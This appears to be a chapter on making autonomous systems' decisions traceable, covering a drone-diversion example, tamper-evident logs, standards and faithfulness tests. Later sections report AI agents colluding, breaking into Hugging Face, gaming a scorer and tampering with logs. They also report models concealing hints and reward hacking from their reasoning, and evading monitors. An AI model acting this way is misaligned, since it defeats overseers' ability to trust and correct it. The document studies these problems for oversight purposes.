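An investigator can start from the turn and work backwards. The aircraft left the planned route because the chance of arriving safely had fallen below 95%. The icing report had lowered that chance, and it was 87 minutes old when the aircraft turned. If the ice had cleared by 13:30, the detour was unnecessary, and the developer should make the system fetch newer reports or discount old ones but can leave the route planner unchanged.

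An operator is most likely to ask why the aircraft didn't take the expected route, and the rejected options show the reason. They also show how close the decision was. The western detour leaves 0.3 kg of fuel above the limit, enough for only 6 km more flying.

Two airliner accidents on Zacharias's 2016 slides show why the record must include where data came from and how the system interpreted it. In 1979 (the slide has 1981), a DC-10 flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica. The crew had loaded incorrect navigation data that someone had entered into a computer on the ground. The navigation system followed the data exactly, so a record of its decisions would have shown nothing wrong. In 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The flight computer was in a different mode and interpreted their entry as 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft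 crashed. A log containing only "3.3" would not show which interpretation the computer had used.

A system's decisions also depend partly on choices people made. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) distinguishes "machine transparency", which covers what happens inside the system, from "assurance transparency", which covers the human decisions made over its lifetime. In the example, people chose the 95% limit and approved the icing model. The record should link to those approvals, because an investigator may conclude that the aircraft followed its rules and that the rules were wrong.

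If a language model makes the decision, the developer also has to store the exact instructions, documents and tool results the model received, along with its version and settings. Even then, the model may give a different answer on a second run, or the supplier may have withdrawn that version. The text the model wrote while deciding belongs in the record too, but it may not give the real reason for the choice.

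### What to show during the task

The full record is too much to read while the aircraft is turning. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) advises designers to work out who needs to understand a system, and why, before choosing a technical method. These needs may differ less than that advice suggests. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of generative AI, found that three stakeholder groups wanted much the same from transparency, but current practice served some far better than others. A designer could therefore keep one record and give each group a different view of it.

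For the operator's view, the best-known design is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed for the US Army. It adapts the three stages of Endsley's model of situation awareness: perceiving, comprehending and projecting. A presentation on the National Academies' website turns the levels into plain questions, which the diverted aircraft's display could answer like this:

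| Level | Question | Display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is going on, and what is the agent trying to achieve? | Turning west; still delivering to the hospital by 15:00 |
| 2 | Why is the agent doing it? | Ice on the planned route; too little fuel for the eastern detour |
| 3 | What should the operator expect to happen? | Arrival at 14:49 with 2.3 kg of fuel; 97% chance of arriving safely |

Each stage of Endsley's model builds on the one before, but a designer can leave out a level of the transparency model. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and its likely result. That would be enough to judge whether the western detour is acceptable. But the operator might not learn that the aircraft had turned because of an old report, and so could not tell the aircraft that the ice had gone.

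Much of the design work is making the system's reasons quick to see. Chen and colleagues describe a display that draws each available vehicle larger the sooner it could arrive, and fainter the less suitable its equipment is. An operator can see at a glance why the system did not choose the nearest vehicle. Another display shows the fuel supply as a row of blocks, coloured by the part of the plan that will use them, with a red line at the refuelling limit. More information still means more to read, and Chen and colleagues expect it to increase the operator's workload. They also expect a good display to lower trust when the system is unreliable.

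Their advice on uncertainty is more debatable. They recommend giving ranges instead of single probabilities, which would help here because the 97% figure doesn't account for the age of the icing report. They also recommend that military displays show the chance of success rather than failure, because people tend to take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. But raising the chance of success from 80% to 97% looks like a modest improvement, even though it cuts the chance of losing the aircraft from 20% to 3%. Showing both figures would avoid imposing one frame on the operator.

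If operators can "drill down", as Zacharias suggests, they can get from the display to the full record. An operator who selects "ice on the planned route" gets the report, the time it was issued and the assumption that the ice hasn't moved. MYCIN's HOW command similarly let physicians move down through its reasoning. For this to work, the system has to link each statement on the display to its grounds when it makes the decision. If a separate program writes the summary later from the raw log, it may supply a plausible reason that the planner never used.

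A record covers only decisions the system has already made. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) gives the example of a soldier driving one truck in a partly unmanned convoy, who needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. To tell the driver, the system has to run its planner on that hypothetical situation and report the result in the driver's terms. This ability is difficult to add late, so the paper describes an approach in which developers specify it in the original requirements, build it in and certify it by testing.

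### Interpretable models and added explanations

An operator can trace the system's reasoning only as far as it is readable. If a neural network estimated the 80% chance of arriving safely by the planned route, the record can store the network's inputs and output. Storing the millions of multiplications between them would not help anyone understand how the network reached its estimate.

One remedy is to explain the network's output afterwards, without changing the network. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published a method for this, called LIME, in 2016. It makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that approximates the network for inputs close to the original. For the aircraft, the formula might show that temperature mattered more than cloud cover.

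The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin opposed relying on such explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation would be wrong in some cases, and the user wouldn't know which. She wanted designers to use models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules.

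Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate. Her main example was predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again. A list of three rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can draw on more than 130 items. So Norvig's objection that transparency makes results worse does not hold for every task.

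Her argument is strongest for data like this, where each input already means something to a person. A single pixel or a fragment of a word means little, and nobody has built a fully readable model that matches the best networks on images or language. Rudin and her colleagues tried to narrow the gap in 2019 with an image classifier that supports each answer with similar-looking parts of training images. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that barely noticeable changes, such as those from image compression, could greatly alter what this kind of network treats as similar. Its explanations make sense only if the network's measure of similarity matches the reader's, so this form of transparency depends on congruent representations.

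Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck model in 2020. The network first estimates concepts that people have chosen, such as cloud, temperature and moisture, and then makes its prediction from those estimates alone. An operator who knows that the sky is clear can correct the cloud estimate and see whether the prediction changes. Researchers later found that the estimates can carry hidden information about the answer, so the concepts may not mean quite what their names suggest.

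For many autonomous systems, it is most practical to put the unreadable part where it does the least harm. The aircraft can use a network to estimate the risk of icing and a readable planner to apply the limits on fuel, time and safety. Its trace then has one gap, at the 80% estimate, which the record should mark rather than fill with a guess. An evaluator can test the icing network separately against real weather.

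### Logs for investigators

The operator needs a few facts within seconds, while there is still time to intervene. An investigator may have months but needs much more information, including what the operator's screen showed and how the operator responded. The investigator must also consider whether someone altered the record, since the manufacturer, the operator or a commander may have a reason to hide what happened.

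The Defense Science Board expected traceability to serve both purposes, as long as the system has adequate communications and its terms mean the same thing to people and machines. It also asked whether a "black box" that could explain a system's actions would increase trust.

No log is completely tamper-proof, but designers can make changes detectable. A common method uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data and that almost certainly changes if the data changes. The system calculates the code for each entry from that entry and the previous code:

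codeₙ = hash(entryₙ, codeₙ₋₁)

If someone later changes the time of the icing report from 12:40 to 13:55, the codes for that entry and every later one no longer match. A person with full control of the log could recalculate those codes, so the aircraft should regularly send its latest code to an organisation that neither the manufacturer nor the operator controls.

The chain protects a log entry only after the system has written it. If the system records a false reason, the chain preserves that false reason. It also can't reveal events that the system never logged. The log creates a secrecy problem too, because an enemy who recovers a crashed aircraft could read its orders and learn how it chooses routes. Encryption reduces that risk, but investigators then need a reliable way to get the key.

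### What standards, policy and law require

The most detailed rules come from the engineering body IEEE. Its transparency standard applies to autonomous systems of every kind, from drones to chatbots. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which defines transparency as an honest transfer of information about the causes of an action, in a form meaningful to the recipient. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. At each level, the evaluator only has to decide whether the system demonstrably has a certain property. In shortened form, the levels for users and investigators of robots are:

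| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave | A device that records the surroundings and plays them back |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | Answers to "why did you just do that?" | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions |
| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if…?" | Reasons for those decisions as well |
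| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The diverted aircraft's record would reach level 4 for investigators if it also met the lower levels. The levels for users don't build on one another, so a designer can provide level 3 without level 2.

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot with a good manual and no log could pass. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and say that manufacturers should state the level for each group. They expect a risk assessment to determine which levels a system needs. In one of their examples, a company planning a hospital cleaning robot decides that the robot doesn't need to record the reasons for its actions, because it has few behaviours and doesn't learn. By the same logic, an aircraft that chooses its own route would need to record its reasons.

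IEEE (2021) lists the final standard, IEEE 7001-2021, as active, and in June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's shop showed no amendments to it. A newer standard, ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), classifies the information that different groups may need. Customers and suppliers can use it as a shared vocabulary for a contract, but they still have to decide how much information is enough.

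Systems that change in use are harder to certify. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* that most standards assume developers can fix the requirements and test the system before deployment. If a system keeps learning, a certificate from last year may describe a model that has since changed. The version entry in each decision record would at least show which model the certificate covered.

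The Pentagon's rules are less specific. "Traceable" is one of five ethical principles for AI that the Department of Defense adopted in 2020. It requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. This makes a system's development traceable, but a contractor could comply without recording why an aircraft turned west. The principle may also have less influence now, because in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that redefined "responsible AI" in terms of objective models and any lawful use.

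Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives feedback on the system's status. The current version dates from January 2023, and the contract terms OpenAI published from its agreement with the department in early 2026 still cited it.

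The EU's AI Act covers civilian systems. It exempts exclusively military ones and leaves most aircraft to aviation law, so it would not directly bind the aircraft in the example. It would cover a program that decides which emergency patients doctors see first, which it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles bear on traceability:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates.
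- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to overreliance, and being able to override or stop it.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. The list includes the time of use and the data that led to a match, but not the reasons for the match. The Act comes closer to requiring reasons in Article 86, which entitles some people affected by a high-risk system's decision to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

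These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI within products that already need safety approval.

None of these rules requires congruence. The closest is the IEEE's demand for information in a form meaningful to the recipient, but that covers how a system explains its reasoning, not how it reasons. A planner could satisfy every rule while searching millions of routes in a way no pilot would. A customer who wants a system to reason like a proficient person has to write that into the contract.

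Most of the rules also require less than the traceability part of the tenet, which requires the rationale behind a given decision. Only the higher IEEE levels clearly require that rationale, and the IEEE leaves the choice of level to others.

### Requirements an evaluator could pass or fail

An evaluator cannot measure whether a system meets the tenet as Zacharias and colleagues worded it. A customer could turn the tenet into requirements like the following, with thresholds that depend on how much harm a bad decision could do.

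| Requirement | Test | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The system records every decision of an agreed kind, such as a change of route, with all seven parts of the record | Draw 300 decisions at random from trials | Any record is missing or incomplete |
| Someone else can reproduce the decision | Engineers who did not build the system rerun 30 decisions from the records alone | Any rerun gives a different choice without a recorded source of randomness |
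| The operator learns of a change in time to act | Trigger unexpected diversions in a simulator | The action, main reason and expected result take more than 5 seconds to appear |
| A trained operator can follow a decision back | Give 20 operators a surprising decision with a known cause | Fewer than 18 find the input or assumption responsible within two minutes |
| Nobody can alter the log unnoticed | A hostile test team changes, deletes and reorders entries | The checking program misses any change |
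| The system reasons congruently at a high level, if possible | Compare its categories and steps with those of proficient planners on new cases | It falls short of an agreed standard, and the contractor cannot show that meeting it was impossible or too costly |

If an evaluator checks 50 records in the first test and finds them all complete, as many as 6% of all records could still be defective, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 complete records, that figure falls to 1%.

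The second test shows that the record contains enough to reproduce the choice, but the system could still have given a false reason for it. In the fourth test, the evaluator plants the cause, for example by giving the aircraft an out-of-date icing report, so that the operators' answer can be compared with the correct one. A log that only engineers can read could pass the first two tests and still fail the fourth.

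The last row follows the full wording of the tenet, which lets a contractor fail the congruence test if evidence justifies it, such as a trial in which a congruent version performed much worse than an unrestricted one. Failures in the other five rows cannot be excused, because the tenet requires a trace whether or not the system reasons as people do.

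## Checking that the trace is true

A system can solve a problem by one method and describe another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

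When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, as people learn to do at school. The researchers traced that exchange too and found the same two paths as before. Goodfire, which also studies the inner workings of models, describes a similar process. To add 6 and 8, a model separately works out the remainders the sum would leave after division by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers, and then combines them.

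Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to add through whatever changes to its parameters produced right answers. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and nothing in training made those explanations match the method it used.

The model's explanation is congruent with human reasoning, even though the model computes the answer differently. An evaluator who compared the explanation with what people say as they think aloud would pass this model. An operator who believed the explanation would also expect the method to work on numbers of any length, as carrying does, but a method that depends on estimating the total is not guaranteed to.

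An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the decision. People often fail this standard too, like the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings. The model's account of carrying also came after its answer, too late to affect it. A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful because the model writes it before answering and reads it back as it continues. Researchers have three main ways to test whether it is faithful.

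### Planting a hint

One way is to plant a cause and see whether the explanation mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to C, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

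In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether models' explanations mention the cues that influence their answers. In one experiment, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. Models then tended to choose A for the new question and give other reasons for it. The researchers read 426 explanations of answers that such cues had influenced, and only one mentioned the cue.

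Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's data and an answer that the model had supposedly obtained without permission. They corrected for answer changes that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

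The same researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them earn the reward without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six tasks, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These tests are artificial, because ordinary questions don't come with planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to plain questions. If a model argues that one river is longer than another, then argues that it is shorter when someone reverses the question, at least one of the arguments did not come from the facts. The rate of such pairs ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. Models that reason at length generally did better, but none was entirely faithful.

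Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks unreliable in one test and almost perfect in the other. The results differ because the reversed questions detect an unstated bias only when it is strong enough to make the model contradict itself, while the planted hint detects any failure to mention a cause the researchers already know about. An evaluator of an autonomous system should probably give more weight to the planted-hint test, since an investigator wants to know whether the record names the cause of one particular decision.

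### Changing the reasoning

A planted hint shows what an explanation leaves out. A researcher can test whether the steps that do appear affected the answer by changing them and letting the model finish. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it or rewording it.

Suppose a language model advises on the route of the aircraft carrying blood, and its reasoning includes the step "the icing report is 87 minutes old, so it may be out of date". The evaluator changes 87 to 7 and has the model continue from there. If the advice stays the same, the report's age may not have affected it, even though the reasoning mentions it. The evaluator can also reword the steps without changing their meaning. If the answer changes, the original wording carried information that a reader would have missed.

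The results depended heavily on the task. On three of the eight sets of questions that Lanham and colleagues used, the model's answers with and without the reasoning differed less than 10% of the time. On a set of algebra problems, they differed more than 60% of the time. A model's faithfulness on school science questions is therefore a poor guide to its faithfulness in planning a route.

An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. The model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have reread the report and corrected the mistake without comment. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), which studies how models recover from such errors, also cites Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank's objection that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside.

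### Comparing the account with internal activity

Lindsey and colleagues answered that objection by examining a language model's internal computation. The model's individual units are hard to interpret because each contributes to many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute model with 30 million units that are more specialised. Many of these units, called features, correspond to ideas people can name. The researchers traced which features influenced which others as the substitute produced an answer. They then suppressed or swapped some of the features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as they had predicted from the trace.

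For example, when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered "Austin". The trace ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The researchers also applied the method to a medical case. The model read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had become active, although nobody had mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. Features for such disorders had also been active, as an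 alternative diagnosis.

This is close to the strongest possible test of congruence, but it covered only one textbook case. In another, about a patient who was tired and short of breath, the researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing two diagnoses against each other.

The same method can distinguish a true chain of thought from a false one. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model arithmetic problems whose last step was to multiply by 5. One required the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed that the model calculated the root. Another required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate without a tool. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation.

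The researchers then added that a person had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model now worked backwards from that answer, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. (The real value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755.) When the researchers changed the person's answer, the model's steps changed to lead to the new one. The written steps look like an ordinary calculation that happens to confirm the person's result, so an operator who wanted a second opinion would only have got their own answer back.

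Internal evidence can also reveal a motive missing from the model's own account. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, and had penalised it for mentioning them. One supposed bias was towards poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for these biases were active in all 100 short conversations they tested. Suppressing these features cut the probability that the model would start such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

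The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The substitute model is also an imperfect copy of the original. In the cosine example, they knew roughly what they were looking for, which an accident investigator might not. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a supplier may refuse. For now, internal evidence is better suited to testing a sample of decisions before deployment than to confirming every entry in a record.

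### Reasoning that is too long to leave out

The low rates in the hint tests do not settle how far to rely on a chain of thought, because using a hint takes almost no reasoning. A model that sees "the answer is C" can pick C without writing anything down. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues argue that hard tasks are different.

The argument depends on how a standard language model is built. For each token the model writes, information passes once through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculation steps it can do in sequence. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, using the text as memory. That text may still be incomplete or hard to understand, but the model could not have reached the answer without it.

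Two studies from the same year support this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint test with hints that took several steps to decode, and the models' reasoning almost always showed them decoding the hint. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked models to do harmful tasks without a monitor noticing (*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, 2025). On tasks that needed written reasoning, the models mostly failed to hide what they were doing unless they had substantial help.

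A trace is more credible when the decision required a long chain of steps, such as choosing a route based on fuel, weather and three possible landing sites, than when the model could have decided immediately and then written a justification. An evaluator can check which case applies by asking the model for an immediate answer. If it chooses the same route without reasoning, the reasoning in the trace may not have produced the choice.

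Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity "fragile" because models may come to do more in a single pass, training may push their reasoning away from readable language, and new designs may let them reason without text. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. The model's system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, calls the decrease "substantial".

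OpenAI cautioned that most of the evidence came from tests in which its staff had told the model to evade the monitors. In its broader tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was concealing messages in ordinary-looking text. It inferred that evasion might largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the argument from necessity. Even so, OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

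This finding concerns monitorability, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. *Lie to Me* cites work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors. The omission is harmful either way for someone trying to trace a decision back.

The model's design may weaken the argument further. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token. Each extra pass allows more reasoning steps that are not written down. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies could take the technique further until people cannot read their models' reasoning at all. A customer's contract should therefore require the supplier to repeat the faithfulness tests after every update.

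### Tracing motive after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, was an attempt to reconstruct from the agents' records what they had done and why. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, examining the period from 26 June to 13 July.

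About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated on an unauthorised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, there were more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept cheated results.

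METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly because they wanted to understand how the scoring program worked. An outsider might have guessed that they wanted to steal the answers. The difference matters for prevention, because locking up the answers would not remove the motive METR found. Both motives involve breaking into the same place, so the investigators could hardly have told them apart from a log of actions alone and needed the agents' reasoning as well.

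The investigators could draw firmer conclusions about the agents as a group than about any one of them. In a post archived by The Code, one investigator wrote that they had "a pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on some important topics, including whether the agents knew that their actions were unwanted, how they thought about helping one another, and what deception they engaged in. The investigator also warned that such incidents are difficult to understand and that this will probably get harder.

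This seems to conflict with the finding that models hardly ever mentioned the flaws they exploited in training. The argument from necessity likely explains the difference. Exploiting a known flaw can take a single step, whereas hundreds of agents working together for days have to write down their plans, if only to share them. An incident involving one quick decision by one agent might leave far less to read.

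According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs. A hash chain preserves forgeries too, so the system has to record the agents' reasoning where the agents cannot write anything else.

The investigators used AI systems to help read the records. According to the archived post, they had no strong reason to think those systems would sabotage the work, but this does not rule out sabotage. The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

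Finding the motive did not explain where it came from. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. It estimates this could take weeks or months. A trace that stops at the agent's reasoning is therefore incomplete.

### Checking the result instead of the reasoning

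When the reasoning is in doubt, people can sometimes check the answer instead, most clearly in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, by hand or by machine, so that a computer can verify every step. If Lean accepts a proof that uses no placeholders or extra assumptions, the theorem follows from the accepted axioms.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely produced. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others could contain errors.

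OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he worries about those without a Lean proof, which are the majority. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. This would help people calibrate their trust, because a list of successes does not show how often a system fails.

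A Lean proof also does not guarantee that the written proof published with it is correct. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and published both a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two did not match. One step in the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. The Lean theorem is weaker, so it does not confirm the written step. Elsewhere, the Lean version reaches a different bound by a different argument.

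They show how this can happen with a school-level example. The claim is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave Astra a false proof of it, which factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that expression equals −1, whereas p(0) is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the successful check as confirmation of the written argument would have accepted a false proof.

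Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI allows that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. This resembles the addition example, in which people can read one method while a different one supports the answer. Here, at least, the answer has been independently checked.

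Translation also causes trouble when a theorem is stated in Lean. Lean verifies only the Lean statement, so a person still has to confirm that it means what mathematicians intended. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, in general, resolving the ambiguities of written mathematics is harder than any problem a computer can solve. No program can therefore do this for every text, but the result does not prevent a competent mathematician from checking one important statement.

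A verified result may still be of little use to people who need to understand it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Checking a result can therefore show that a system is trustworthy on that problem without making the system transparent.

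People relying on a result also need access to it. Hindustan Times reports that on 26 October OpenAI claimed a proof of part of another famous problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page text while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders can't check the reasoning or the result until the text is released.

Autonomous systems seldom face problems as well defined as a theorem, but a program can often check part of a decision:

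| Decision | What a program can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Take the western detour | 84 km at 0.05 kg per km leaves 2.3 kg of the 6.5 kg of fuel, above the 2 kg limit | Whether there is still ice on the planned route |
| Turn one aircraft behind another | The predicted paths stay at least 5 nautical miles apart | Whether the positions are accurate and the pilots will comply |
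| See one emergency patient before another | The system applied the hospital's written rules | Whether the patient is sicker than the rules suggest |
| Identify an aircraft as hostile | It matches the agreed criteria, if the sensor data are right | Whether it is hostile |

The check is only as good as the facts and rules that people give it, just as Lean depends on the statement of the theorem. It works best for the fuel and the separation distance, where someone can define the right answer in advance. Nobody can do that for a forecast, a diagnosis or another pilot's intentions. The outcome may eventually show whether the system was right, but an operator deciding whether to fire cannot wait for it. For these judgements, the operator has only the system's past record, any independent source of information, and a trace whose faithfulness somebody should have tested beforehand.

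## Testing whether transparency leads operators to rely on the system when they should

An operator can have a faithful trace and still use it poorly. A trace is useful if it leads the operator to take good advice, or refuse bad advice, more often than they would without it. A tester can check this by counting those decisions with and without the trace.

### Counting decisions

The test has to include some wrong advice, and the tester has to know in advance which advice is wrong. Each decision then falls into one of four groups:

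| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator accepts it** | Correct acceptance | Over-reliance |
| **Operator rejects it** | Under-reliance | Correct rejection |

MAHALO's air traffic controllers never received advice that was known to be wrong, so their results could not fill the right-hand column. The second experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) used a design that can. Students steered a simulated ship with the help of an aid, and 8 of its 32 recommendations to turn were wrong. In one condition, the aid also displayed its confidence, which the researchers had tied to each recommendation's actual reliability, so the display could help participants tell good recommendations from bad.

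Testers usually give operators a trust questionnaire as well. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark et al., 2017) treats trust as a person's intention and reliance as the behaviour that follows from it. One can change without the other, as in this hypothetical test of a display that explains the system's advice. Half of the advice is wrong, and the operator has only two possible actions, so rejecting wrong advice means choosing the correct action.

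| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust score, out of 7 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Good advice accepted | 70 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Bad advice accepted | 30 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 |

Operators trusted the system more and accepted more of its advice, but the number of correct decisions they made did not increase. The gap between their acceptance rates for good and bad advice is 40 percentage points in both columns, so they were no better at distinguishing the two.

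The same display would look much better in a test where the system was right 90% of the time. If operators received 180 pieces of good advice and 20 of bad, and accepted each kind at the same rates as before, the display would raise the number of correct decisions from 140 to 164. The operators would still be no better at judging advice. They would score higher only because they accepted more of it, and they would have scored 180 by accepting all of it. A tester should therefore report the acceptance rates for good and bad advice separately. The higher score is a benefit if all mistakes are equally serious. But operators would also accept nine pieces of bad advice instead of six, so it may not be a benefit if rejecting good advice delays a delivery while accepting bad advice leads to shooting down an airliner.

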